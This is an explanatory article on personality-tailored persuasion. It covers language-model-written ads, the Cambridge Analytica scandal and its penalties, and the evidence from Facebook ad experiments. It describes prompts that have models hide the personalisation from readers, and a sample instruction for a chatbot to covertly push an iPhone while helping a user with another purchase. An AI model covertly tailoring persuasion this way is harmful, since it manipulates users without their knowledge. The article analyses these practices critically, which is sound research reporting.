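# Psychographic targeting with language models: how well personality-tailored persuasion works and how it can be regulated

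## What is psychographic targeting, and what does a language model add to it?

Psychographic targeting means choosing or writing messages for people according to their psychological traits, such as personality, values or motives. Advertisers and political campaigns both use it. It is best known through Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that built personality profiles of American voters. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the messages.

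An iPhone advertisement is a simple example of the practice. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for an iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The model wrote copy for "the life of the party" that praised the phone's "bright, colorful design" and ended with "So come on, let's party!" When the researchers changed a few words of the prompt to request an ad for someone "reserved and quiet", the model praised the same phone's "sleek, understated design" and wrote that it "won't draw attention to itself".

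### Personality as a set of scores

Demographic targeting sorts people by facts such as age, sex, education or postcode. It puts two 34-year-old women who live on the same street and earn the same salary in one group, even if one loves crowds and the other avoids them. Psychographic targeting tries to distinguish people by psychological differences like this one. Microtargeting is a broader term for sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on any personal data. For example, an ad shown only to women over 50 in one county is microtargeting but not psychographic targeting.

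Most of the research describes personality with the Big Five, the standard model in psychology. Its traits are openness (curiosity and a taste for art and new experience), conscientiousness (order and dependability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and sympathy) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Everyone falls somewhere on a continuous scale for each trait.

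Researchers usually measure that position with a questionnaire. Matz and colleagues used one with 30 statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A person's score on a trait is the average of their ratings for the statements about it, with the ratings reversed for statements that describe the trait's opposite end. In the first group of 120 people, the average extraversion score was 3.78 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, was 1.15, so someone who scored 4.93 was one standard deviation more extraverted than average. These scores are fairly stable. When some participants retook the questionnaire six to nine months later, their old and new scores correlated at 0.88 on average.

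The scale has no built-in cutoff between introverts and extraverts, so researchers choose one. In a later experiment, Matz and colleagues called roughly the bottom third "low" and the top third "high". Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) split their sample at the median in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, which puts people just above and just below the median in opposite groups despite their nearly identical scores. A message "for introverts" goes to many people who are only slightly introverted.

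### Inferring the trait, writing the message, delivering it

To target people by personality, a campaign has to estimate each person's traits, write a message that suits them, and deliver it to them. The estimating step, called trait inference, was automated first. Few voters or shoppers will fill in a questionnaire for an advertiser, but software can estimate their scores, with a good deal of error, from Facebook likes, the wording of posts, profile pictures, card spending or smartphone sensor data. Delivery was automated too. *Ads that talk back*, a slide presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, describes the usual arrangement, in which advertisers make fixed ads for target audiences and a bidding system matches ads with people.

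People still had to write each message, so a campaign could know a great deal about its audience and have only a handful of messages to send. If each of five traits can be low or high, there are 32 possible profiles, and adding a middle level makes 243. A copywriter can write two versions of a phone ad in an afternoon, but nobody commissions 243. Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, call the double task of knowing the person and fitting the message the "identification-customization" challenge.

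Language models greatly reduce the work in the second half, writing messages to suit each personality. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and the models then continue whatever prompt a user supplies. In their last experiment, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write a separate advertisement for a weekend in Rome for each of 297 people whose personality scores they already had. Each ad was tailored to the trait on which the person's score was furthest from the middle. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness was therefore treated as low in conscientiousness. One ad for people low in conscientiousness included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?", while an ad for extraverts described nightlife "until sunrise". The generic ad, which ChatGPT wrote with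 no information about the reader, mentioned the Colosseum and local trattorias.

Models can also help with the other two steps, profiling and delivery. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on Teeny and Matz's research, people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, which makes chat histories a rich source for profiling, and a chatbot could also ask users for useful details. The chatbot can then deliver the tailored message in the same conversation. The *Ads that talk back* slides include sample instructions for a chatbot to advertise an iPhone 14 to John, aged 32, by appealing to his interest in tech and finance while it helps him with a different purchase. This example is microtargeting but not psychographic targeting, because John's profile contains no personality traits.

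### How a model receives a profile

Trait-conditioned generation means having a model write with a description of the recipient's traits in its prompt or its training data. The simplest method is to name one trait in the prompt. For the Rome ads, Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the label, for example a person who scores low on conscientiousness, and left it to infer what such a person would like. For Nike sneakers, they translated the label into adjectives such as "disorganized and careless". Both prompts told the model not to mention personality in the ad, but one of the Rome ads for extraverts ended by inviting the reader to "experience the extraverted side of life".

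Xu and colleagues wrote longer prompts. They told GPT-4 to act as a senior advertising specialist, use at most 100 words, and keep readers from noticing that the ad was personalised. The ad for people "open to new experiences and artistic" called a smartwatch "a timepiece of art", while the ad for the "down-to-earth and traditional" offered "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments". The ads differed in content as well as tone, and arguably only the second gave a good reason to buy the watch. An experiment comparing them therefore tests both the strength of their arguments and their fit to personality. Xu and colleagues' remedy was to fix the product's core features in the prompt and let only the style vary.

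A fuller profile can go into the prompt in the same way. Matz and colleagues tried this with several traits at once but disliked the result because ChatGPT wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, instead of a single message for a person who is both open-minded and introverted. They went back to one trait per ad. The model was GPT-3.5, from 2023, and later models may well do better. Profiles can also mix psychology with other data. One example from Matz and colleagues is a toothpaste ad for an extraverted man of 33 who would pay up to $6.

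The remaining route is for a developer to train the model further on personal data, such as records that pair people's profiles with the messages they responded to. The model can then learn associations that nobody has to state in a prompt. This takes far more data than a one-line instruction, and an outsider who reads the prompt may not be able to tell why a message took the form it did.

### Reading the numbers

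Persuasion experiments report their results in several units. Two of the examples in the table below come from the iPhone and Rome experiments. A third comes from *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 702 experiments on messages matched to people's motives, needs and values. The last two rows use invented figures.

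| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient (β) | Change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more of the trait | β = 0.40: people one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations (about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale) further towards the extravert iPhone ad |
| Cohen's d | Gap between two averages, divided by a standard deviation | d = 0.16: people rated the personalised Rome ad 0.24 points above the generic one on a 7-point scale |
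| Correlation (r) | Strength of a straight-line association, from −1 to 1 | r = .20: the average advantage of matched messages in the 702 experiments |
| Odds ratio | Odds of an outcome with one message, divided by the odds with another | 60% accept an offer instead of 50%: odds of 1.5 against 1, so a ratio of 1.5 |
| Percentage points | One percentage minus another | 60% instead of 50%: 10 points |

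With two groups of equal size, an r of .20 corresponds roughly to a d of 0.4. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the message accounts for, here 4%. Most choices in persuasive writing have even smaller effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, such as whether to tell a story or to stress gains over losses, and found typical average effects of about r = .10.

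Odds ratios need the most care because they don't show the starting point. A rise from 1% to 1.5% also gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, but it is a change of only half a percentage point, compared with ten in the table's example. Percentage points are the easiest unit to picture. The Climate Advocacy Lab, summarising a review of dozens of US experiments on climate messages, puts the average effect at one changed mind for every 43 people who see a message, or about 2.3 percentage points. A shift of 2.3 points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale is different, since it could come from many people each moving slightly without anyone changing sides.

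Every estimate also has a margin of error. The β of 0.40 for the extravert iPhone ad came from a test with 120 people. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.16 to 0.63. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, the estimate fell to 0.29.

### What researchers measure, and what they compare

Interpreting an effect size requires knowing which outcome was measured. Perceived persuasiveness is the easiest to measure, because participants just rate statements like "This is a persuasive ad". Attitude change takes more work, because researchers have to measure people's opinions and compare them with a control group's. Behaviour is what people then do, such as clicking, buying, donating or voting.

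Published papers do not always label their outcomes according to these distinctions. Xu and colleagues report "attitude change", but they measured it by asking people which of two messages made them feel more positive about the topic. This is a judgment of the messages, so it belongs with perceived persuasiveness. Matz and colleagues also measured willingness to pay, which is a stated intention, as no participants bought a phone. In one of their experiments, participants rated matched messages higher than mismatched ones, but the difference in willingness to pay was too small to detect.

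Ratings of an ad's persuasiveness are probably some guide to its actual effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude after correcting for measurement noise. But a correlation across people does not show which of two ads works better. For example, people who already like iPhones may rate two iPhone ads highly and report warm attitudes after seeing either one. That alone would produce a sizable correlation, even if the better-rated ad changed attitudes no more than the other.

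The choice of comparison matters just as much. Comparing a message with no message shows whether it persuades, while comparing a matched message with a generic one shows what the profile adds. Comparing a matched message with a mismatched one, written for traits the reader does not have, combines the benefit of a good fit with the harm of a bad one. The first iPhone experiment made this last comparison by having participants mark a point on a scale between the extravert ad and the introvert ad. If an extravert preferred the extravert ad, it may have won her over or the introvert ad may have put her off, and possibly neither changed her mind about phones.

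Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, tried to separate the two effects. They showed each of 1,101 Americans one of three adverts for a fictional charity that worked on crime and policing. One appealed to liberal values, one appealed to conservative values, and one was politically neutral. Their regression coefficients can be used to calculate the expected attitude towards the charity for a moderately liberal and a moderately conservative reader, each one standard deviation from the middle of the sample. The figures are in standard deviations above or below the average attitude.

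| Reader | Matched advert | Neutral advert | Mismatched advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately liberal | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.72 |
| Moderately conservative | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

For the liberal reader, the matched advert beats the mismatched one by a full standard deviation, which is a very large effect for this field, but it beats the neutral advert by only 0.03 standard deviations. For the conservative reader, the matched advert has no advantage over the neutral one. Without the neutral advert, the results would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring, but almost all of the gap comes from the harm done by the mismatched advert. Matching does help at the far ends of the political scale, where the matched advert beats the neutral one by about 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations.

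These adverts were openly political. Mismatches of personality may do less damage, because an introvert who sees a phone advert themed around partying will probably take less offence than a liberal who sees a conservative appeal. Generic adverts are also rarely as neutral as the charity's. As Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out in their meta-analysis, writers usually design generic messages to appeal to the average person, so a generic message may already match much of its audience. In that case, a profile adds most for people the generic advert fits badly.

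## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did its personality targeting work?

Executives of SCL Group, a London company that worked on elections around the world, set up Cambridge Analytica in 2013 with Alexander Nix as chief executive. Robert Mercer, a Republican donor, invested $5 million in it, according to CNN (2018). The firm acquired personality scores for about 30 million Americans, based on Facebook data that an app had collected under a false promise. Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent different messages to different personality groups in early 2016, then gave up the approach. Nobody ran a controlled test of whether those messages changed anyone's vote.

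### From a paid survey to 30 million scores

The idea came from academic research on predicting personality from Facebook likes, the pages that users publicly endorse. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, did the work for SCL. Kogan (2018) told British MPs in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* that two colleagues who had already built such a model dropped out after asking for $500,000. SCL thought this too much for a commercially unproven product. Kogan co-founded the company Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL in June 2014.

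That summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited between 200,000 and 300,000 people, at three or four dollars each, to answer personality and other questions. SCL paid about $800,000 for this. Participants also logged in to Facebook through Kogan's app, which collected their likes and basic details and those of their Facebook friends, who had never used the app. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would end this access to friends' data, but gave existing apps another year.

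GSR used survey takers' answers and likes to model which likes went with which traits. It then used the model to predict the traits of their friends, for whom it had likes but no survey answers. GSR and SCL matched the results to American voter files by name, date of birth and location. The combined records included a voter's address, age, voting frequency, likely party and predicted personality, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020).

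According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the firm (FTC, 2019), almost half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then began showing a message that it would not "download your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook IDs, which lead straight to a named profile. The app's terms of service, which were behind a link, listed names among the data GSR would take and gave GSR the right to sell all of it. Kogan later criticised Facebook's and its apps' terms as "hard to find, easy to miss" in his statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018).

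Accounts of the harvest give different totals because they count different things. The first reports, in March 2018, put the total at more than 50 million profiles, a figure repeated in The New Daily's *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018). Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide. Cambridge Analytica received about 30 million profiles, all of Americans. Regulators call the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan says this was a later quiz version with a few hundred users, whose data never went to SCL.

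### How accurate the scores were

Kogan told MPs that the scores were "highly inaccurate". He estimated that GSR was right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. He didn't define "right" in his written evidence, but if errors on different traits were independent, both figures would imply that GSR got any one trait right about 40% of the time. Randomly guessing low, middle or high would be right a third of the time.

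He also said that the scores beat random guessing but were less accurate than assuming that everyone is average on every trait. Such scores can still sort people by personality slightly better than chance, which a campaign can't do if it treats everyone as average. Suppose the average extraversion score is 3.8 and a voter's true score is 4.2. Guessing the average misses by 0.4 and a prediction of 5.0 misses by 0.8, but only the prediction correctly marks her as more extraverted than average.

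Kogan had a reason to play down the data, because he was publicly accused of helping to manipulate an election. But the ICO's investigators, who had no such motive, reached a similar view from the firm's own files. The models had some success with the people whose data trained them, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". It also found internal messages in which staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

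### What the firm claimed and what it held

SCL advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans" in its marketing material. The ICO found documents that allow a rough check of this claim. These are the main files on individuals that it could identify as of September 2015.

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
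| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all five files would have had about 4,100 data points, but most people appeared in only some of them. The ICO had no complete list, so it said only that the brochure's claim may have been an exaggeration. Most of the data was ordinary commercial data that any campaign could buy. Ten data points per person described personality, and these covered fewer than one in seven of the 230 million adults cited in the brochure.

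The methods were ordinary too. The firm's analysts downloaded free software libraries, tried various standard models and kept those that predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. Some of the likes in the database also had little to do with personality. A person who likes a page called "Obama the worst president in US history" reveals a good deal about how they vote, and a campaign can use that without estimating their personality.

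### The Cruz and Trump campaigns

Cruz's campaign is the clearest case of psychographic targeting in the affair. According to NHPR's *What Did Cambridge Analytica Do During The 2016 Election?*, it divided voters into six psychological groups. "Timid traditionalists" got different calls, emails and flyers from "temperamental" voters, even when the issue and Cruz's position were the same. Nix publicly took credit when Cruz won the Iowa caucuses. But the campaign was growing sceptical and phased out the groups after the South Carolina primary.

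Part of the reason was that the firm's voter model had performed worse than the campaign's own in a direct test, according to CNN. A former Cruz official told the network that knowing which party's primary someone had voted in was far more useful than knowing whether they liked Taylor Swift on Facebook. The campaign still paid the firm $5.8 million over the election cycle. Some Republican campaigns had a motive to hire Cambridge Analytica regardless of its product, because they did not want to offend the Mercer family.

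Donald Trump's campaign hired Cambridge Analytica in the summer of 2016 and paid it just under $6 million, including a single payment of $5 million that one former official said was for television advertising. In late summer the campaign compared a Cambridge Analytica model with one from the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's national organisation. Two former officials said the RNC's model was far more accurate at identifying likely Trump supporters from the same raw data. The firm's staff did other work, including daily polling and tools for deciding where to hold rallies.

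Trump's staff have consistently denied using personality targeting. Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, rejected it in an interview for CBS News' *Facebook "embeds," Russia and the Trump campaign's secret weapon*, saying he did not consider it sinister but "I just don't think it works." CNN points out that by 2018 campaign aides had an obvious incentive to distance themselves from the firm. But the most convincing denial came from inside the company, before the scandal. In December 2016 Matt Oczkowski, Cambridge Analytica's head of product, told a forum hosted by Google that "we actually didn't really do any psychographics with the Trump campaign", even though the company had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. Its executives admitted the same to the New York Times in early 2017, according to Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018).

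The campaign did microtarget its ads heavily. Parscale told CBS that it ran 50,000 to 60,000 versions of its ads on an average day, mostly made by software that varied the wording, pictures and button colours to see what people clicked. One household in Ohio might get an ad about tax while the neighbours got one about childcare. Targeting people by issue and past response in this way doesn't require personality scores.

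The denials are incomplete. The ICO suspected that someone had used part of Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, though it could not trace any particular data to any particular ad. It also found signs that the firm had applied models based on predicted personality to RNC data. The firm had a second pro-Trump client, a super PAC (a political fund that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with the candidate). emptywheel's *Trump’s Campaign Didn’t Use Cambridge Analytica’s Pyschographics; Did His SuperPAC?* (2017) raised the possibility that this group used personality targeting, which statements by the campaign's own staff don't settle.

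The most troubling allegation about the Trump work is that the campaign tried to deter Black Americans from voting, which doesn't depend on personality targeting. Channel 4 News' *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting* reported on a leaked campaign database in which an algorithm had sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight audiences. One, labeled "Deterrence", contained 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32% of the population but 61% of that audience. The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020) reported that Trump's re-election campaign called the report "fake news" and that an aide said the 2016 campaign never used the material. Facebook kept no public library of political ads in 2016, so outsiders can't check which ads these voters saw.

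### The disclosures and the collapse

The Guardian reported in December 2015 that the Cruz campaign was using data harvested from Facebook. SCL staff searched their servers for Kogan's data and deleted what they found in early 2016. In April 2017 they deleted more, and Nix signed a certificate for Facebook stating that all of it was gone. The ICO later found that the firm's employees were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

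The story became a scandal on 17 March 2018, when the New York Times and the Observer published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had been SCL's contact with Kogan. Days later Channel 4 broadcast undercover footage in which Nix boasted about bribing and entrapping politicians and claimed that his firm had run all of Trump's digital campaign. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica from its platform, the company's board suspended Nix, and on 1 May the company and SCL began insolvency proceedings.

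### The Brexit referendum

Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum, used a Canadian contractor called AggregateIQ. The company used Vote Leave's own data to build "lookalike audiences", groups of Facebook users who resemble the people on a list. Some research papers still say that Cambridge Analytica worked for Vote Leave, but the ICO's findings contradict this. The two firms are easy to confuse because AggregateIQ had built campaign software for SCL in the United States and placed ads for SCL's clients, and SCL had paid some of AggregateIQ's Facebook bills directly. AggregateIQ says it was only ever a software supplier.

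Cambridge Analytica had some contact with Leave.EU, another campaign to leave the EU. The ICO found that the firm had done a limited amount of analysis for the campaign on the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party. That work went no further, and the ICO concluded that the firm was otherwise not involved in the referendum. Kogan's data could not have played a part, because the data he gave SCL was about registered voters in the United States.

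These findings are narrower than some of the headlines about them. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that pro-Brexit figures were presenting a letter of limited scope as proof of no wrongdoing. The complaint is fair, since the same letter lists penalties that Vote Leave (£40,000) and Leave.EU (£15,000) had paid for breaking the law. But the complaint does not affect the conclusion about Cambridge Analytica.

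### What the penalties were for

| Date | Who | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Kogan and Nix | FTC settlements requiring them to delete the data and not to mislead people about data again | Alleged deception of app users |
| 24 July 2019 | Facebook | $5 billion to settle FTC charges | Allegedly deceiving users about their control over their data, in breach of a 2012 order |
| 4 November 2019 (date paid) | Facebook | £500,000 fine from the ICO | Failing to protect users' data from harvesting |
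| 6 December 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | FTC order to delete the data and everything built from it | False promise to app users and false claims about a privacy scheme |
| By October 2020 | SCL Elections | £18,000 fine | Failing to comply with an ICO enforcement notice |
| By October 2020 | Nix | Seven-year ban from serving as a company director | Conduct at the SCL companies |
| December 2022 | Meta, Facebook's owner | $725 million to settle a class action by users | Allegedly sharing users' data improperly |

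All of these cases concerned deception, data handling or the running of a company, not personality-tailored messages, so no regulator had to decide whether such messages work. The FTC's ruling against Cambridge Analytica rested on narrow grounds, including a false promise not to collect names. Because the promise was explicit, the commission could presume that it mattered to users, according to the FTC's own account of the decision (2019). The firm was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody contested the evidence. Hunton's *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case* notes that the order covered "equations and algorithms" as well as the data. If only the Facebook records had been deleted, the firm's successors would have kept whatever the models had learned from them.

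The FTC's $5 billion fine against Facebook was only partly about Cambridge Analytica, although people often describe it as the Cambridge Analytica fine. In its announcement of the penalty (2019), the FTC called the Cambridge Analytica case "related, but separate". Its charges against Facebook covered the sharing of friends' data with app developers in general, as well as facial recognition and the use of security phone numbers for advertising.

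### Alarm, scepticism and the missing test

The House of Commons committee that investigated the affair was alarmed. In 2018 its chairman, Damian Collins, described "a crisis in our democracy" based on targeting citizens without their consent, as quoted in the Society for Computers and Law's *Commons Select Committee’s Interim Report on Disinformation and ‘fake news’*. The DCMS Committee's final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), warned that "the very fabric of our democracy is threatened" when technology amplifies propaganda during elections. Much of the committee's argument is about secrecy. It wanted voters to know who had paid for a message and why they were receiving it. That is a good reason for transparency whether or not the messages persuade anyone, but it is not evidence that they do.

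Political scientists were more doubtful. Eitan Hersh, who testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote in a follow-up letter, *Responses to Questions for the Record* (Hersh, 2018), that Facebook likes probably don't correlate highly with personality traits, and that those traits are in turn an imperfect guide to what a campaign wants to know about a voter. Because information is lost at both steps, the total loss is large. Kogan went further and told the Senate that there was "almost no chance" that his data could have helped a campaign. In BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team*, Republican strategists said much the same, and one compared such products to "snake oil", though some of the strategists were the firm's competitors.

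The sceptics have the stronger case about what the firm could prove. Nobody measured whether its messages had an effect, so they may have had one. The two head-to-head tests in the Cruz and Trump campaigns compared how well models predicted things about voters, not how well messages persuaded them. To test persuasion, a campaign would have had to randomly assign voters to receive a matched message, a generic message or no message, and then compare how they voted.

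It is too late to reconstruct such a comparison from the records. The ICO reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents but could not establish which data had shaped which ads, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the firm's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. When MPs asked the Information Commissioner about this, she replied that the senators had never contacted her office, according to the hearing transcript published by UK Parliament.

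Election results can't fill the gap. Cruz won Iowa and lost South Carolina while his campaign was using the same six personality groups.

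## How large were the effects of personality-matched messages before language models?

Before language models, psychologists and advertisers tested personality-matched messages written by people. In surveys, people rated an ad somewhat higher when it suited their personality. In the largest field test, which ran on Facebook, matched ads sold about 50% more than mismatched ads, or roughly five extra sales for every 100,000 people reached. Facebook's choice of whom to show each ad may explain part of that gain. Most of the gain also disappears when matched ads are compared with showing everyone the better of the two kinds of ad.

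### Five advertisements for one phone

Later work on personality matching often builds on *Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012), which showed 324 survey respondents five advertisements for the same mobile phone, each written for a different Big Five trait. People rated an ad more favourably the better it fitted their own traits. The experiment measured opinions about ads for a single product, and because every ad was aimed at some trait, it compared better fits with worse ones, not with a generic ad.

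The result also depended on who wrote the ads. For *Personalized Emphasis Framing for Persuasive Message Generation*, Ding and Pan (2016) recruited writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each writer received a description of a car and a recipient's personality and values scores, picked one of eight features of the car to stress, and wrote a short sales message. The writer then repeated the task for someone with the opposite profile. When 145 new people chose between two such messages, 77 (53%) preferred the one written for a profile like theirs, which is too close to 50% to count as an effect. Ding and Pan point out that experts had written the ads in the phone experiment, while most of their own writers were amateurs.

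They then asked 594 people to rank the eight car features by importance and looked for links between these rankings and people's Big Five traits and values. Only one of the 40 possible links between a personality trait and a car feature was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. For values, seven of the 40 links were significant. For example, people who care about status ranked luxury higher, and people who value tradition and security ranked safety higher. The analysis included all ten scores at once, which may have hidden some personality effects, because openness as a trait overlaps with openness to change as a value. Even so, people's values would have been more useful than their personality for writing a car ad.

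### The Facebook campaigns

Sandra Matz, who later led the iPhone and Rome experiments, tested personality-matched messages in real advertising instead of surveys. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, in which the researchers counted clicks, purchases and app installations.

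Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes but not by their personality. The researchers used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users had taken a 100-item personality test and shared their likes. For each page, they averaged the extraversion scores of the users who liked it. They kept pages that had at least 400 such users and near-middle averages on the other four traits, then picked the ones with the highest and lowest average extraversion. The extravert list included "Making People Laugh" and "Slightly Stoopid", and the introvert list included "Stargate" and "Computers". They entered each list into Facebook's targeting form, which limited the ads to people associated with at least one page on that list.

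A single like is weak evidence of someone's personality. Users who liked the extravert pages were on average 0.54 standard deviations more extraverted than the typical user, while those who liked the introvert pages were only 0.20 standard deviations less extraverted. If the second group's scores were normally distributed, about 42% of these "introverts" were more extraverted than average. Matz and colleagues therefore regard their results as a conservative estimate of what better profiles could achieve.

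The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 for seven days. Professional designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and each audience saw both kinds. The last column of the table shows purchases divided by people reached.

| Audience | Ads | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introvert (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
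| Introverts | Extravert (mismatched) | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | Extravert (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introvert (mismatched) | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |

About one person in 300 clicked, and about one in 8,000 bought something. The two matched rows total 238 purchases from 1,576,505 people, or 15.1 per 100,000. The two mismatched rows total 152 from 1,553,488, or 9.8 per 100,000. The matched rate is 1.54 times the mismatched rate, which is the paper's headline result for purchases. The difference is 5.3 per 100,000, so the retailer had to show matched ads instead of mismatched ones to nearly 19,000 women to gain one more sale.

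A difference that small may still matter a great deal to a shop. The whole campaign cost roughly £3,800. The costs the researchers report for each group work out to about £8.06 per sale with matched ads and £12.66 with mismatched ones.

Matched and mismatched ads had the same click rate, 0.33%. Among people who clicked, 4.6% of those shown a matched ad went on to buy, compared with 3.0% of those shown a mismatched one. The two figures in the paper's abstract, "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases", come from different campaigns.

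The extra clicks came from the second campaign, for a crossword app, which reached 84,176 Americans and led to 500 installations. This time the researchers matched ads to openness. People who saw a matched ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app, or about one extra installation for every 650 people shown a matched ad. All of the gain came from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after seeing the matched ad and 0.41% after seeing the mismatched one. People high in openness responded about equally to both ads, and if anything slightly better to the mismatched one (0.54% against 0.48%).

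The third campaign was the only one that included a standard advertisement. A games company wanted to promote a bubble-shooting game to people who played similar games and whose likes suggested they were rather introverted. The company's standard text began "Ready? FIRE!" and the introvert version began "Phew! Hard day?" The introvert version led 0.37% of the people it reached to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the standard text, a difference of one installation per 2,000 people. But a restful puzzle may appeal to more people than intense action, whatever their personality. Further analyses in the paper suggest that general appeal was not the whole explanation. Showing both versions to extraverts would have tested this directly, but the campaign had no extraverted audience.

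### Who saw which ad

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic problem in a 2018 letter to the journal. In an experiment, researchers assign messages at random, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. In these campaigns, Facebook's software chose who saw each ad. It is designed to show ads to the people most likely to respond, so the groups may have differed in more than the message they saw.

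*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta decides who sees an ad. Each time a user is about to see one, advertisers compete in an automatic auction. An ad's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how likely that user is to click or buy. Suppose the software learns that an extravert-themed beauty ad does well with women who often shop online for a night out. It will then show the ad to more of these women, and an audience chosen for extraversion probably contains more of them. The matched ad would then reach keener shoppers and sell more, even if its wording persuaded nobody.

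Matz and her co-authors replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The pattern in the beauty campaign partly supports them. Software that found better customers for one of the ads would have raised that ad's sales in both audiences. It could have imitated a matching effect only by finding better customers for the introvert ads among introverts and for the extravert ads among extraverts. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for age. However, Facebook gave them only totals for groups of users, so they could not adjust for most of the other information its software had about each person.

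Some of their numbers seem to reflect how the delivery software chose who saw each ad. In the crossword campaign, the ad written for people low in openness reached 18,210 of them, while the other ad reached only 8,926. Assigning the ads at random with equal odds would not produce this gap, though different budgets or auction prices could. In the beauty campaign, the ads drew equal clicks but unequal purchases. Two explanations fit this odd result equally well: matched ads may have gone to women who were readier to buy, or they may have attracted more likely buyers because they suited them.

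Evidence from Meta, Facebook's owner, has since shown that the problem is common. Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared versions of a campaign. For each test, they compared the audiences for each version on 86 characteristics, including age, friend count and the internal scores Meta uses to choose ads. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Differences that large appeared in 0.16% of comparisons from another 3,204 tests, in which Meta randomly picks people to see no ads from the campaign. These tests date from 2025, and Facebook's software in the 2010s may have behaved differently.

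Burtch and colleagues also found that researchers can largely avoid the problem if both versions have identical goals, audiences, budgets, bids and placements. Only three of the 181,890 tests met all those conditions. The team found 17 more in a search covering two years, and none of the 20 showed signs of unequal audiences. Researchers could therefore repeat the 2017 campaigns with a much cleaner comparison.

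Byron Sharp, a marketing professor, objected on other grounds. In the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, he notes that click rates were low in every group and that the highest rate came from a mismatched group, introverts shown extravert ads. He reads the table correctly, but the difference is tiny (0.36% against 0.35% for the matched ads), and introverts clicked slightly more than extraverts on both kinds of ad. Introverts shown extravert ads also bought the least. Matz and her co-authors replied that their effects were robust. The low rates are a good reason to quote absolute numbers beside the percentages, but they don't show that matching failed.

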